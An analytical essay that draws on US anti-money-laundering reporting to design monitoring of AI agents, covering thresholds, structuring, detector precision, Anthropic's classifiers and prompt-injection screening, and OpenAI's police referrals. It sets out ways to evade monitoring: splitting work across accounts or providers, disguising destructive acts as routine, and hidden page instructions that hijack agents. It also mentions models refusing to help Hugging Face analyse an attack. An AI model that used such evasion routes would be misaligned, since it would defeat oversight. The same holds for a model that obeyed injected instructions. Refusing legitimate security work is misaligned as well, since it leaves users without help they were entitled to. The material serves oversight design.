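It is a crime to split a transaction to avoid a currency transaction report (CTR), even if the money came from a legal business such as selling lunches. A bank should file a suspicious activity report if it suspects a customer of doing this, which is called structuring. Banks reported more than 900,000 instances of structuring in each fiscal year from 2019 to 2023. Many investigators told the Government Accountability Office that exposing structuring is one of the CTR's main benefits, because criminals who try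 to avoid the report draw attention to themselves. Homeland Security Investigations also worried that a higher threshold would make it harder to prove that a suspect knew about the threshold.

The same mechanism affects people who only dislike filling in forms. Many bank representatives said that some customers, when asked for personal details, cancel a large transaction or break it into smaller ones. A customer who does this to keep her name out of a government database may be committing a federal crime, and the bank then has to send the government a longer report about her. Anthony (2026), in testimony for the Cato Institute, objected that banks had filed reports because a transaction was below $10,000. A deposit on either side of the threshold can therefore lead to a report.

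Adding up deposits also requires banks to know who made the small ones. Some banks take the details of anyone who deposits $500 or more, in case the day's total later passes $10,000, and others take them for every cash transaction. Three large banks read the rules differently and collect no such details below the $10,000 threshold. By contrast, one bank had currency transaction reports that named more than 750 parties. Investigators complained that such reports can combine unrelated transactions and are hard to follow.

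FinCEN can also lower a threshold for a limited place and time with a geographic targeting order. The first version of the order for the south-western border covered cash transfers of $200 to $10,000 at money services businesses in 30 ZIP codes. Six months later, FinCEN raised the lower limit to $1,000 to reduce the burden on honest businesses, but extended the order to whole counties, according to *FinCEN Expands Southwest Border GTO, Raises Reporting Threshold*. The September 2026 version dropped California and Arizona and went back to ZIP codes in Texas and New Mexico. It runs until 1 March 2027, Morrison Foerster reports. In those areas, someone who wants to send $9,900 without a CTR has to split it into at least ten payments. A courier could avoid this by driving to a ZIP code outside the order, where one payment is enough.

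A separate order, directed at benefit fraud in Minnesota, covers outgoing international transfers of $3,000 or more, whether or not they seem suspicious. Banks must report the recipient's date of birth, phone number and email address, although the recipient is often not their customer (Faegre Drinker, 2026).

Attempts to lower a threshold for everyone have met more resistance. In 2020, FinCEN and the Federal Reserve proposed lowering the threshold for keeping records of transfers into or out of the US from $3,000 to $250. FinCEN proposed the same cut for its Travel Rule, which requires institutions to pass on information about a transfer to the next institution that handles it. The proposals drew nearly 3,000 comments, many of them form letters. Some commenters warned that the change would burden small institutions and push people who send money home towards channels with less oversight.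 The agencies withdrew the proposals on 9 November 2026, and both thresholds remain at $3,000, according to EconoTimes' *FinCEN and Fed Withdraw $250 Cross-Border Transfer Proposal* (2026).

### The 2026 proposals for a risk-based regime

An alternative to changing the threshold is to rely more on the risk-based approach, as US regulators proposed to do in 2026. FinCEN and three of the agencies that supervise banks and credit unions published matching proposals on 7 April, and the Federal Reserve followed on 7 July.

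The $10,000 threshold would stay, but banks would have to include FinCEN's priorities in their risk assessments and put most of their effort into higher-risk customers and activities. Supervisors would concentrate on "significant or systemic" failures and less on minor technical ones. A bank could then spend less time on the restaurant owner's file and more on a customer whose company has no visible business, without fearing a penalty for a minor paperwork error.

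All of these rules were still proposals in late October 2026, when the law firm Morrison Foerster reviewed them. FinCEN had withdrawn a 2024 proposal to make way for its current one, and had closed its consultation in June. Paul, Weiss, another law firm, notes that FinCEN's rule would take effect twelve months after the final version is issued, so banks are unlikely to have to follow it before late 2027.

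Agent providers could adopt the idea more easily than the $10,000 threshold, because it doesn't require a common unit. But it gives them a lot of discretion, and a provider that judges risk badly, or by a customer's nationality or surname, would be harder to catch than one that failed to report a sum above the threshold.

### Possible units for agents

The table adds to the measures that Chan and colleagues suggested and shows how a user could stay under the threshold for each one.

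| Unit | What it would catch | What it would miss | How to stay below it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power used | Very large deployments of agents | A fraud or an act of sabotage that takes few steps | Spread the work over several accounts, hosts or days |
| Money moved | Large purchases and thefts | Threats, leaks, deleted files | Make smaller payments from several cards |
| Number of copies | Mass messaging, or an agent that keeps starting sub-agents | One agent with access to something important | Run fewer copies for longer, or divide them among accounts |
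| Permissions held | An agent that can both open patient files and send them out | Harm done with ordinary permissions, such as sending email | Give each permission to a different agent and let the agents pass messages |
| Kind of action | Grave single acts, such as wiping a hospital's backups | Harms that nobody put on the list | Break the act into unlisted steps, or disguise it as something routine |
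| Capability of the model | Use of models that can, for instance, find new software flaws | Harm that a weaker model can do | Use the strong model for the hardest step only |

Computing power is the easiest of these to measure, since cloud hosts already bill for it, but a fixed limit would become unsuitable even faster than the $10,000 threshold has. As ordinary customers give agents longer jobs, more of them would exceed the limit for harmless reasons. More efficient models would also let a criminal do the same damage with less computing. Inflation caused only the first of these problems for banks. A regulator would have to revise the limit often, and the CTR's history suggests that this may not happen.

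Copies of an agent are hard to count. If an agent hands work to ten sub-agents for one minute, some providers might reasonably record one agent and others eleven.

Permissions and capability describe what an agent could do, so an automatic report based on either would name people who had done nothing yet, including every user of a strong enough model. Both seem better suited to deciding how much care a provider should take. For example, a provider might verify the identity of anyone who uses its most capable model for security work, and keep a fuller log for agents that can open patient files. This would be a risk-based approach, and neither measure requires a report to the government.

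Basing a threshold on the kind of action has an advantage over using the other units, because some harmful acts, such as deleting a hospital's only backup, can't be split into harmless parts. An attacker would have to disguise the deletion instead, for example as a routine clear-out of old files. An IT manager who retires an old server issues similar commands, so the provider needs someone to judge the context, much as a bank does before filing a SAR. I still think a short list of grave actions is the most promising basis for an automatic trigger, provided that the trigger first leads to a pause and a human check inside the company.

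Lawmakers could also copy the offence of structuring and forbid people to split agents' work to avoid a report. Purpose might be easier to prove than in banking, since a user may have typed "keep every account under the limit" into the instructions. But companies also divide work among accounts for honest reasons, such as billing each department separately. An agent might also split the work on its own to finish faster, and a court would then have to decide whose purpose counts.

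### One fraud, fifty accounts

Suppose a provider with two million accounts must report any account whose agents contact more than 1,000 strangers in a day. A fraudster wants AI agents to write to 20,000 pensioners in one day, pretending to be their bank. Doing this from one account would reach twenty times the limit, so the fraudster opens fifty accounts that each contact 400 people, and none of them reaches the limit.

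Someone who wants to do an amount *X* under a limit of *T* per account needs at least *X*/*T* accounts, which here is twenty. Using fifty would keep each account well under the limit. If each account costs $5 to set up, fifty cost $250. Identity checks help mainly by raising that price. The fraudster could also send 1,000 messages a day from one account for twenty days. To notice that, the provider would have to count messages over longer periods, and so keep everyone's records for longer.

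The provider could lower the limit to 300 strangers, much as FinCEN lowered its own limit near the border. But if one account in a hundred belongs to a recruiter, an estate agent or a club secretary who contacts that many, the provider would report 20,000 innocent customers along with the fifty accounts it is looking for.

Linking the accounts is more precise. The provider could start with the payment cards, phone numbers and identity documents it already holds. If one card pays for all fifty accounts, the provider can add up their messages and get a total of 20,000. Banks do roughly this when they combine deposits they know belong together. Linking accounts reveals little new about other customers, but it fails against a fraudster who uses fifty stolen identities.

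The provider could also compare network addresses, devices and login times. Fifty accounts that run from one machine and start work in the same minute probably have one owner. But this comparison would also group the accounts of people who share a home, student hall or office, and it would tell the provider fairly accurately where its customers are and when they work. The fraudster can avoid being grouped by renting fifty separate connections.

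The fraudster can't split the place where victims reply so easily. All 20,000 messages have to direct victims to a phone number, website or bank account, and running fifty of those takes much more work than opening fifty accounts with the provider. So the provider could extract every phone number, link and bank account number from its customers' outgoing messages and count how many customer accounts sent each one, which would quickly expose the fifty. But software would have to search the messages of two million customers to find them, or 40,000 accounts for each guilty one. By the definition used here, this is mass surveillance, even if no record leaves the company.

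The provider could make the search less intrusive by replacing each phone number with a scrambled code, deleting the codes after a day, and showing an employee only the codes for numbers that more than ten accounts had sent to over 1,000 strangers in total. Staff would then never see most customers' messages. But a campaign group whose fifty volunteers each write to 400 neighbours, with the same phone number at the bottom, would also exceed these thresholds. An employee would have to read some of the messages to rule out abuse, and would learn who belongs to the group. If the group is a trade union or a religious minority, its membership list may be more sensitive than anything in the messages.

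The fraudster could also open ten accounts at each of five providers. No provider would then see more than ten accounts with the same phone number, so none would raise an alert. To find the fraud, the providers would have to compare the phone numbers in their customers' messages. If they did so openly, each would learn whom its competitors' customers were asking people to call. Encrypted matching might let them find the shared number without revealing the rest.

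## Detecting suspicious activity and counting false alarms

The search for a shared phone number would have caught both the fraudster's fifty accounts and the campaign group's fifty volunteers. Any system that looks for suspicious behaviour flags some innocent people, and where wrongdoing is rare, the innocent people flagged can easily outnumber the guilty. Banks have decades of experience with this problem but have measured it less well than one might expect.

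### From transaction to alert

Most banks' monitoring software checks for suspicious payments after they happen, in daily, weekly or monthly batches, according to *The Future of Transaction Monitoring* (Redhead, 2021), which drew on 63 interviews with compliance staff, regulators, police and others. A few newer financial companies stop suspicious payments in real time.

The most common method is a set of rules. A rule might pick out several payments just below a round sum, money that arrives and leaves within hours, or a burst of activity in an account unused for a year. Banks often set a minimum amount for a rule and vary it by type of customer, so $9,000 in cash might raise an alert for a translator but not for a restaurant.

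Other alerts occur when a customer's activity departs from their profile, such as the restaurant owner's usual $2,000 a day. Profiles go out of date when everyone changes their habits at once. Redhead reports that during the Covid-19 pandemic, some banks saw cash-based alerts fall steeply while cases of "unusual" online activity rose. Most of those customers had presumably just stopped going to shops.

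A bank can train a machine-learning model on past activity and its staff's decisions about it, then use the model to score new activity without anyone having to write rules. If the examples are mostly old suspicious activity reports (SARs), the model learns to imitate old decisions, including the bad ones. In its *Statement on Effective Monitoring for Suspicious Activity, Part I* (2024), the Wolfsberg Group, an association of large international banks, therefore recommends also training on other cases, such as those that staff found by hand or that came to light through police requests. Many banks have not yet adopted machine learning. *Anti-money laundering pros find expanding uses for AI. But adoption remains slow*, a survey of 850 specialists by SAS, which sells such software, called adoption "modest".

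Whatever method it uses, the bank has to decide how broad its criteria for suspicious activity should be. Broad criteria catch more crime than narrow ones, but they also flag a great deal of innocent activity. Staff test different settings on old data, but those data don't show who was laundering money. One specialist told Redhead that "launderers don't leave a calling card", whereas a fraud victim rings the bank.

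### How staff clear an alert

The largest banks have three levels of investigators. The first removes obvious false alarms. Banks often hire new graduates in cheaper countries for this work, which a former investigator compared to "drinking from a fire hose". The second level looks for real grounds for concern. Investigators at either level can close an alert. The remaining alerts go to the third level, often people with police or intelligence experience, who can consult more databases and recommend filing a suspicious activity report (SAR).

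FinCEN's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Proposed Renewal; Comment Request* (2020) estimated that it takes 20 minutes to decide whether a case warrants a suspicious activity report (SAR), and another 25 to record the reasons if it doesn't. A "case" here is an alert that wasn't dismissed on first review. FinCEN left out the cost of running the software, sifting the alerts and building the cases because it lacked the data.

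Those earlier stages probably account for most of the work. The Bank Policy Institute (2024), a lobby group for large American banks, put the total at 21.41 staff hours per SAR filed. It surveyed 15 banks and divided the annual hours of the staff involved by the number of SARs, so the figure includes time spent on alerts that did not lead to a SAR. In a 2020 study of 11 banks of all sizes, GAO found that monitoring and investigating alerts made up about 83% of the cost of suspicious activity reporting, and writing and filing the reports about 7%.

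### How many alerts become reports

The largest count comes from the Bank Policy Institute's 2018 survey, *Getting to Effectiveness*. Nineteen member banks, with assets from about $50 billion to more than $500 billion, reviewed roughly 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed over 640,000 SARs. That works out to about 4%, or one SAR for every 25 alerts. The banks employed more than 14,000 people on compliance with the Bank Secrecy Act and anti-money-laundering rules, at a cost of about $2.4 billion.

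That 4% is only a rough guide. The alerts concerned money laundering, but FinCEN noted that the SARs also covered fraud, so the share of money-laundering alerts that led to a report was probably lower. But several alerts about one customer can end up in a single SAR, which would make the true share higher. The banks also belonged to a lobby group that wanted to change a regime it called "outdated and misaligned". The survey's summary gives a separate 4% figure for the median share of SARs that led to a follow-up inquiry from law enforcement, at banks that kept track.

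Thirteen banks in the survey also estimated what share of their cases became SARs, and the average was 42%. If that rate held for all nineteen banks, about 1.5 million of their 16 million alerts would have become cases, and staff would have dismissed roughly nine in ten alerts at the first look.

Other figures vary widely. One community bank in GAO's study reviewed about 7,000 alerts in 2018, investigated 60 and filed nine SARs. EY (2018) surveyed banks in Europe and neighbouring regions and found that conversion rates had not improved since 2014 and differed greatly between lines of business.

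| Cases | Share that became reports | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts at 19 large US banks, 2017 | About 4% | Calculated from Bank Policy Institute |
| Cases left after a first look, at 13 of those banks | 42% | FinCEN |
| Alerts at one US community bank, 2018 | About 0.1% | GAO |
| Alerts in retail banking | 14% | EY, cited by Redhead |
| Alerts in capital markets | 0.2% | EY, cited by Redhead |
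| Alerts, as estimated by most interviewees | 2–10% | Redhead |
| Referrals from front-office staff, as estimated by interviewees | 50–60% | Redhead |

Employee referrals do far better than software alerts, probably because the employee has already ruled out innocent explanations. A bank teller who knows that a restaurant hosted a wedding on Saturday won't report its large deposit on Monday.

None of these percentages measures precision, the share of flagged activity that is actually harmful. A SAR records a suspicion, and banks seldom learn whether it was right. They can also raise their conversion rate without finding any more crime. In testimony to Congress, Baer (2017), who later headed the Bank Policy Institute, said that compliance officers had "powerful incentives" to file as many SARs as possible, to protect themselves in case a customer turned out to be a criminal. A bank lobbyist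 has an interest in making that argument, but the incentive does exist, because a bank can be fined for missing a criminal and loses very little by filing an unnecessary report.

### Where "90 to 95% false positives" comes from

Articles about bank monitoring often claim that 90 to 95% of alerts are false positives. *End the False Positive Alerts Plague in Anti-Money Laundering (AML) Systems*, a 2017 guest post by Furst on the website of a company that sells detection software, attributed the figure to a report by the consulting firm PwC. That report was probably *From Source to Surveillance*, from September 2010. Redhead cites it as one of four sources for a table of industry estimates, but gives no sample or method for it. So the claim is at least several years older than the surveys above, and articles have repeated it without giving whatever evidence PwC had.

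It may still be about right for many banks. Most of Redhead's interviewees put the share of false alarms at 80 to 90%, and the Bank Policy Institute's numbers imply that about 96% of alerts led to no report. But an alert without a report isn't always a false alarm, because the bank may have found something odd and decided to review the customer instead of filing a report.

Banks usually use "false-positive rate" to mean the share of alerts that turn out to be harmless, but in statistics, and in the rest of this section, it means the share of harmless activity that a detector wrongly flags. The statistical rate can be tiny even when nearly every alert is false. Redhead estimates that fewer than 0.005% of monitored transactions end in a report. If one alert in twenty becomes a report, the software flags fewer than 0.1% of transactions, so a bank with "95% false positives" has a false-positive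 rate below 0.1% by the statistical definition.

### Ten million agent sessions

Three numbers determine a detector's precision. The base rate *p* is the share of all activity that is harmful. The catch rate *s* is the share of harmful activity that the detector flags, and *f* is the false-positive rate. Then

precision = (*s* × *p*) / (*s* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*))

The top line is the harmful activity that the detector flags, and the bottom line is everything it flags.

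Suppose a provider runs 10 million agent sessions a day and one in 100,000 is harmful, so 100 are harmful each day. Its detector catches 99% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. The detector then produces 99 true alerts and about 10,000 false ones a day, so its precision is just under 1%. If a person needs 20 minutes to review each alert, as FinCEN assumed for a bank's case, the provider needs about 420 reviewers, each spending a full eight hours a day on alerts.

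The false-positive rate makes most of the difference:

| False-positive rate | False alarms a day | Precision | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | About 100,000 | 0.1% | About 4,170 |
| 0.1% | About 10,000 | 1% | About 420 |
| 0.01% | About 1,000 | 9% | About 46 |
| 0.001% | About 100 | 50% | About 8 |

For half of its alerts to be true, the detector can flag only about one in 100,000 harmless sessions, about the same as the proportion of all sessions that are harmful. Improving the catch rate hardly helps, because catching all 100 harmful sessions would add only one true alert a day and leave precision at about 1%.

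The base rate here is an assumption. If one session in 10,000 were harmful, the original detector's precision would rise to 9%, and in a group where one session in 1,000 was harmful, it would reach about 50%. This supports the risk-based approach, because a detector raises fewer false alarms per true alert when it is used where harm is more common. But the provider first has to know which users belong to the riskier group, and the label can be unfair to most of them. The banks in the 2018 survey classed about 2.36 million customers as "high risk", and at the median bank only about 6% of those customers were the subject of a SAR that year.

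Whether a precision of 1% is acceptable depends on what happens after an alert. Someone whose agent runs ten sessions a day would set off the detector by chance three or four times a year. That would be a small nuisance if the agent then asks "Do you really want to send this?", but intolerable if the provider closes their account or reports them to the police each time.

### Adding a second check

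The obvious remedy is to check every alert again before a person sees it. Suppose a second detector also catches 99% of harmful sessions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. About 100 of the 10,000 false alarms remain, along with 98 of the true alerts. Precision rises to about 50%, and eight reviewers can handle the alerts, but the system misses one more harmful session a day.

That calculation works only if the second detector still has a false-positive rate of 1% on sessions that the first wrongly flagged. Those sessions are not a random sample. They might include a teacher asking an agent for an example of a phishing email, or a company testing its own defences. The same alarming words may cause both detectors to flag these sessions wrongly.

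If one in ten of the false alarms is of this kind and fools the second detector every time, about 1,090 remain instead of 100. Precision drops to about 8%, and the provider needs around 50 reviewers. If half of the false alarms fool both detectors, roughly 5,000 remain and precision is about 2%. The provider has to test the second detector on sessions the first one wrongly flagged, because tests on ordinary sessions would not reveal this problem.

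Two checks are less likely to fail together if they use different evidence. Having a model reread the teacher's request adds no new evidence, but checking her account might show that a school pays for it. To reduce false alarms this way, the provider has to collect and keep more information about everybody. It could also ask the user, who often knows the answer. That requires no new records, but it is useless if the user is the fraudster.

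### How Anthropic screens its agents

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has described several layers of screening. The first consists of classifiers, which sort activity into categories. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* explains that these are Claude models instructed or trained to detect particular violations of the company's rules. Several can run at once while a conversation continues, and the company combines them with human review.

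An agent that operates a computer needs protection from web pages as well as from bad users. A page can contain hidden instructions meant to take control of the agent, an attack called prompt injection. According to Anthropic's 2025 documentation, *Computer use*, classifiers check the agent's screenshots for such instructions, and if they find any, the agent asks the user to confirm the next action. This is a good use for an imprecise detector because the user is already there to clear false alarms. Businesses that run agents unattended can ask Anthropic to turn the protection off, but then nobody is there to notice if an agent is hijacked.

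Classifiers check for known types of harm, usually in one interaction at a time. To find other types, Anthropic had a model summarise each interaction and then summarise the summaries. This gave staff an overview of how people were using its agents, so they could decide which activity to examine more closely. The method might expose the fraudster's fifty accounts even if each message looked like an ordinary note from a bank. The summaries are also new records of what users did, and Anthropic restricts access to them in the same way as to the original text.

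Detection is easier when the provider has a list of what it is looking for. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic made 15,079 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearing house for reports of child abuse images. Of these, 12,614 came from software that matched a file's digital fingerprint to a known image, according to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). Another 2,018 came from a classifier for previously unknown images. No equivalent list exists for most harmful things an agent can do, and an agent working for a bank may send the same email as one working for a swindler.

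### What appeals show about errors

*System Trust and Reporting* gives neither a false-positive rate nor a catch rate for Anthropic's classifiers, but its counts of bans and appeals offer some indirect evidence. From January to June 2026, Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals, and overturned 42,000 bans.

Anthropic reversed about 0.4% of its bans, but nearly 11% of those that users appealed. If the bans that weren't appealed were wrong as often as those that were, the company would have banned about 1.2 million accounts by mistake. The real number is probably much lower, because a spammer with a thousand throwaway accounts has little reason to contest each ban. But some innocent users give up or open another account instead of appealing, so the 42,000 bans reversed is probably lower than the number of mistaken bans.

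The trend is hard to interpret too. Anthropic had banned 1.45 million accounts in the previous six months, about an eighth as many. It upheld 1,500 of 36,000 appeals, or about 4%, in the second half of 2024, according to its *Platform Security* (2025). The higher success rate in 2026 could reflect more mistakes or more generous reviewers. Not all the bans are for misuse, since Anthropic also closes accounts that break its rules on which countries it serves.

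Many false alarms don't lead to a ban, so they don't appear in these figures. For example, when commercial models refused to help Hugging Face analyse the attack on its systems, the company lost time but kept its account. Users may not know that a classifier has flagged them, and a user who just gets a worse answer, with no explanation, has nothing to appeal against. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported in June that Anthropic would start disclosing such decisions when they concerned national security.

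Providers could produce better evidence with fairly little extra work. Reviewers already decide whether each alert they see was justified, so a provider could publish the number of alerts for every classifier and the share of reviewed alerts found justified. It could also have outsiders re-examine a random sample of the decisions, with the users' consent or with identifying details removed.

### Harm that nobody flags

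Missed cases are harder to count than false alarms because nobody has a set of them to examine. Banks look for them in two main ways. They temporarily loosen a rule, for example by lowering its threshold by a tenth, and see whether staff find anything suspicious among the extra alerts. They also review SARs that began with a tip from staff to find out why the software missed the activity. The Wolfsberg Group expects little from small threshold changes because they only reveal crimes that resemble the ones the rule already catches.

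The same banks argue in the Wolfsberg Group's *The Wolfsberg Statement on Effective Monitoring for Suspicious Activity, Part II* that regulators should not require a new system to detect everything a bank used to consider suspicious, provided that it finds better leads. This would save the banks money, but the base-rate arithmetic partly supports their argument. A bank that must keep every old type of alert can only add new ones, which leaves its investigators less time for each.

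A provider could test its detector by having staff act out harmful sessions and counting how many it flags. The 99% in the worked example could come only from a test of this kind, which would be weak evidence about methods the testers hadn't thought of. Checking the detector on real sessions is much harder. Suppose it missed half of the harmful sessions, or 50 a day. If reviewers read 10,000 randomly chosen unflagged sessions every day, they would find a missed one about once every 20 days. They would read about 200,000 harmless sessions for each one they found, and the work would require another 417 reviewers.

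Harm can also continue after the software correctly raises an alert. A tired reviewer may close a true alert because the last two hundred were false. A manager may misread the evidence, as happened at OpenAI in July 2026. Both cases would still count as detections.

### When AI does the reviewing

Human review is expensive, and AI models can already do part of it. The Wolfsberg Group suggests that language models could explain to investigators why the software raised an alert, summarise the risk and propose next steps. This would be especially useful when the software uses machine learning, because no single rule explains the alert. But an investigator who starts from a persuasive summary is no longer a fully independent check. *Becoming Suspicious Across Borders* warns that the output of such systems can shape the human decision in advance, particularly when there are so many alerts that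 investigators have little time to disagree.

If a model does the whole review, the cost falls much further. FinCEN's 2020 estimates put the average cost of reviewing cases at about $49 an hour. At that rate, the 420 reviewers in the example cost about $165,000 a day. If an AI model could review a session for one cent, it would clear all the alerts for about $100 a day. It could read all ten million sessions for $100,000, which is less than the cost of having people read only the alerts.

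A provider would have good reasons to have AI reviewers read every session carefully. They might catch harm that the quick classifiers miss, and after a disaster the company would find it hard to justify having skipped the reviews to save money. Until now, the cost of labour has limited how many innocent people have their activity examined beyond a quick automated check. In the example, reviewers look at the activity of about 10,000 of them a day, out of ten million. This limit protects privacy, though nobody designed it to, and cheap AI reviewers would remove it.

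A quick classifier already searches every session, but an AI reviewer is more intrusive because it can work out what a user was trying to do, connect one day with another and write down its conclusions. The classifier might give the restaurant owner a fraud score of 0.02, which reveals little about her, but a reviewer explaining why she isn't a fraudster might record that she is behind on her rent and looking for a divorce lawyer. *Becoming Suspicious Across Borders* describes a similar change in banking, from occasional human judgements about particular transactions to the continuous scoring of everyone.

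More reading doesn't guarantee fewer mistakes, either. If the reviewer and the classifier are versions of the same model, they are likely to misunderstand the same innocent users, such as the teacher. A provider could restrict the AI reviewer to flagged sessions and delete its notes on everyone it clears. The reviewer would then closely read about 10,000 innocent users' sessions each day instead of nearly ten million, but the provider would have to accept that some harmful sessions go unread.

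## Suspicious activity reports and their use

If a bank cannot explain an alert, it may have to file a suspicious activity report (SAR). American banks have filed these reports for about thirty years, so there is plenty of evidence about who uses them and what for. AI companies have begun to report some of their users to the police in a similar way, and several laws now require the companies to report failures of their own systems.

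### Filing a report and keeping it secret

Banks, casinos, securities brokers, insurers and money services businesses all have to file SARs. The 30-day deadline becomes 60 days if the bank can't identify a suspect, according to Mondaq's *FinCEN and banking regulators issue new FAQs on suspicious activity reports*. If the activity continues, the bank can file one report for each 90-day period, within 30 days of the end of the period. FinCEN may therefore not learn of a payment made on the first day of a period until four months later.

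The law protects a bank from lawsuits over its SARs, although courts have disagreed about whether the bank must have filed in good faith. The restaurant owner would probably never sue, because the bank is not allowed to tell her that it has reported her. FinCEN's *Joint Statement on Suspicious Activity Report Confidentiality Considerations Regarding Communications with Customers* (2026), issued with four banking regulators on 2 September, gives the reasons for this secrecy. Disclosing a report could alert a suspect, discourage banks from reporting and endanger the people who file the reports.

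The regulators issued the statement because banks had asked what they could still say to customers in fraud cases. The statement doesn't change the law. A bank may not reveal a SAR or anything that would show one exists, but it may discuss the facts behind it, including dates, amounts and parties. It can ask the restaurant owner where her cash came from, or tell her it is closing her account because of suspected fraud. The regulators accept that someone who knows the rules might guess from this that the bank has filed a SAR.

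This gives her a chance to correct the bank's mistake before she loses the account. It doesn't help her with the SAR itself, because she can't dispute a report she doesn't know about.

### Why banks "cry wolf"

The economist Előd Takáts modelled how fines for missing a crime can make banks' reports less useful in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011). In the model, a bank watches transactions and reports some to the government, which uses the reports to decide what to investigate. The bank can never be certain that a transaction is criminal. It gains nothing when a launderer is convicted, so it reports only to avoid fines. The government can learn from a report that the bank was suspicious, but not how suspicious.

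The bank's decision can be written as a simple rule. Let *q* be the probability, in the bank's judgement, that a transaction is criminal, and *c* the cost of filing a report. Let *F* be the fine the bank can expect if it stays silent about a criminal transaction, after allowing for the chance that nobody finds out. On average, silence costs the bank *q* × *F*, so it files a report whenever

*q* > *c* / *F*

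There is no penalty for an unnecessary report in this rule. Raising the fine lowers the level of suspicion at which the bank files.

Suppose filing a report costs $100 and the bank has three groups of odd transactions: 100 that are each 50% likely to be criminal, 1,000 that are each 5% likely and 10,000 that are each 0.5% likely. Investigators have time for 500 reports and can't tell from the reports which group a transaction belongs to, so they choose at random.

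| Expected fine | Bank files above | Reports | Criminal transactions reported | Criminal transactions investigated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 10% | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| $10,000 | 1% | 1,100 | 100 | About 45 |
| $100,000 | 0.1% | 11,100 | 150 | About 7 |

The bank reports three times as many criminal transactions with the highest fine as with the lowest, but investigators reach only about a seventh as many. Takáts adds that a bank has little reason to examine a transaction carefully if it will report it anyway. In the extreme case it reports everything, which is as uninformative as reporting nothing. He found the pattern in American data from the years after the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001, when banks faced larger fines and filed more reports but money-laundering prosecutions fell. Prosecutors' priorities and other things also changed in those years, so the data support the model only modestly.

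Takáts proposed smaller fines and a fee for each report. If the expected fine is $10,000, a $900 fee raises the cost of filing to $1,000, and the bank again reports only transactions that are more than 10% likely to be criminal. The fee has to be set according to the fine, because with an expected fine of $1,000, the same fee would stop the bank from reporting even transactions that are 50% likely to be criminal.

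American regulators have moved some way towards the first remedy with 2026 proposals that would lower the fine a bank can expect for one missed customer. Mondaq reports that in October 2025 the regulators also told banks, in answers to their questions, that they don't have to record their reasons for not filing a report. In the model, making it less work not to file has the same effect as charging a small fee for reports.

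But fear of large fines may lead compliance officers to keep filing reports regardless of what the new rules say. FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in fines across three cases in fiscal year 2025, and in August 2026 it fined UBS Financial Services a further $125 million for wilful violations, according to Morrison Foerster.

The model's weakest assumption is probably that investigators pick reports at random. In practice they can read a SAR's written explanation, and they often search the database for the name of someone they already suspect. Millions of reports about other people don't slow down that kind of search much, so over-reporting does more damage to the search for new suspects than to work on existing ones. How investigators search makes no difference to the people named in unnecessary reports.

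### What it means for a report to be useful

Financial firms filed 4.8 million SARs in fiscal year 2025, up from 4.3 million three years earlier, along with 21.5 million currency transaction reports (CTRs). FinCEN's best evidence that investigators use these reports comes from the tax investigators at IRS-CI, who searched them in 94% of their cases that year. According to FinCEN, at least one report named the main subject in 88.6% of the cases IRS-CI opened, and 11.7% of its cases began with a report.

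These three percentages measure different things. Suppose a former waiter tells IRS-CI that the restaurant owner is hiding income. An investigator opens a case and searches for her name, so the case counts as searched. The search finds the CTR for her $11,500 in cash, so the case is also linked to a report. But the case began with the waiter's tip, and the CTR may add nothing to what her bank statements would have shown.

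The 94% shows that searching is routine, as one would expect when a search takes seconds. The 88.6% is hard to interpret without knowing what share of similar people who were never investigated also appear in reports. About two-thirds of IRS-CI's main subjects had a currency transaction report, but people who own cash businesses tend to have them whether or not they pay their taxes.

The 11.7% is better evidence, because IRS-CI might never have looked at those people without the report. FinCEN's figures imply that about 10% of IRS-CI's new cases began with a SAR and about 1% with a CTR, although banks file more than four CTRs for every SAR. On this measure, a bank's judgement is far more useful to investigators than a fixed threshold. The measure leaves out reports that changed the course of a case already under way, for instance by revealing a second bank account. CTRs may be more useful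 there.

The FBI's figures mostly measure how many of its cases are linked to reports. In fiscal year 2025, 38.8% of its active investigations into complex financial crime were linked to SARs or CTRs, as were 15.1% of those into international terrorism. The FBI also counted 2,795 convicted people who were "tied to" reports, but this doesn't show that the reports helped to convict them. About 1,400 users of FinCEN's search tool answered a survey, and 91% of those who search the data found it valuable. FinCEN warns that the low response rate may limit the usefulness of the results.

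Critics instead measure the share of reports that anyone used. Europol's *From Suspicion to Action* (2017) found that authorities in the EU investigated only about 10% of suspicious transaction reports further, a share unchanged since 2006. GAO put the share of American CTRs opened through FinCEN's portal at about 5.4%.

Both sides can be right. If 10,000 investigations a year each relied on ten reports, every investigation would have benefited, but more than 99% of the year's 26 million SARs and CTRs would still have gone unused. Investigators can find the database valuable even though reporting most of the people in it served no purpose. The unused reports are more relevant for judging how much the system intrudes on privacy.

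Pol (2020), in *Anti-money laundering: The world's least effective policy experiment?*, estimated that the whole regime affects less than 0.1% of criminal finances and that compliance costs more than a hundred times what authorities recover. The first figure depends on very rough estimates of how much criminals earn. The second leaves out benefits other than recovered money, since reports can also help to put people in prison and may deter others. Even so, his cost comparison would have to be wrong by a factor of more than a hundred for recoveries alone to cover the costs.

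One small FinCEN programme recovers a much larger share of the money it looks for. When a victim reports a transfer lost to online fraud, FinCEN asks its counterparts abroad to help freeze the money. Victims reported about $363 million to the programme in fiscal year 2025. The counterparts froze half of it, and $95.5 million went back to victims that year. The programme has an advantage because someone has already identified the stolen payment. It also acts quickly, while a SAR can arrive a month after the money has gone.

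### OpenAI's reports to the police

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), software first flags an account or conversation, and trained staff then read it in context. They pass the most serious cases to a closer investigation that uses structured criteria. If the company finds "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", it notifies the police.

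OpenAI's standard for contacting the police used to be stricter. In June 2025, its software flagged an account belonging to the person who later carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. About a dozen employees reviewed the conversations, which described gun violence, and some wanted to contact the Canadian police, according to The Next Web (2026). The company's leaders decided against it and closed the account. The user opened a second one, which OpenAI found only after the police had released the shooter's name.

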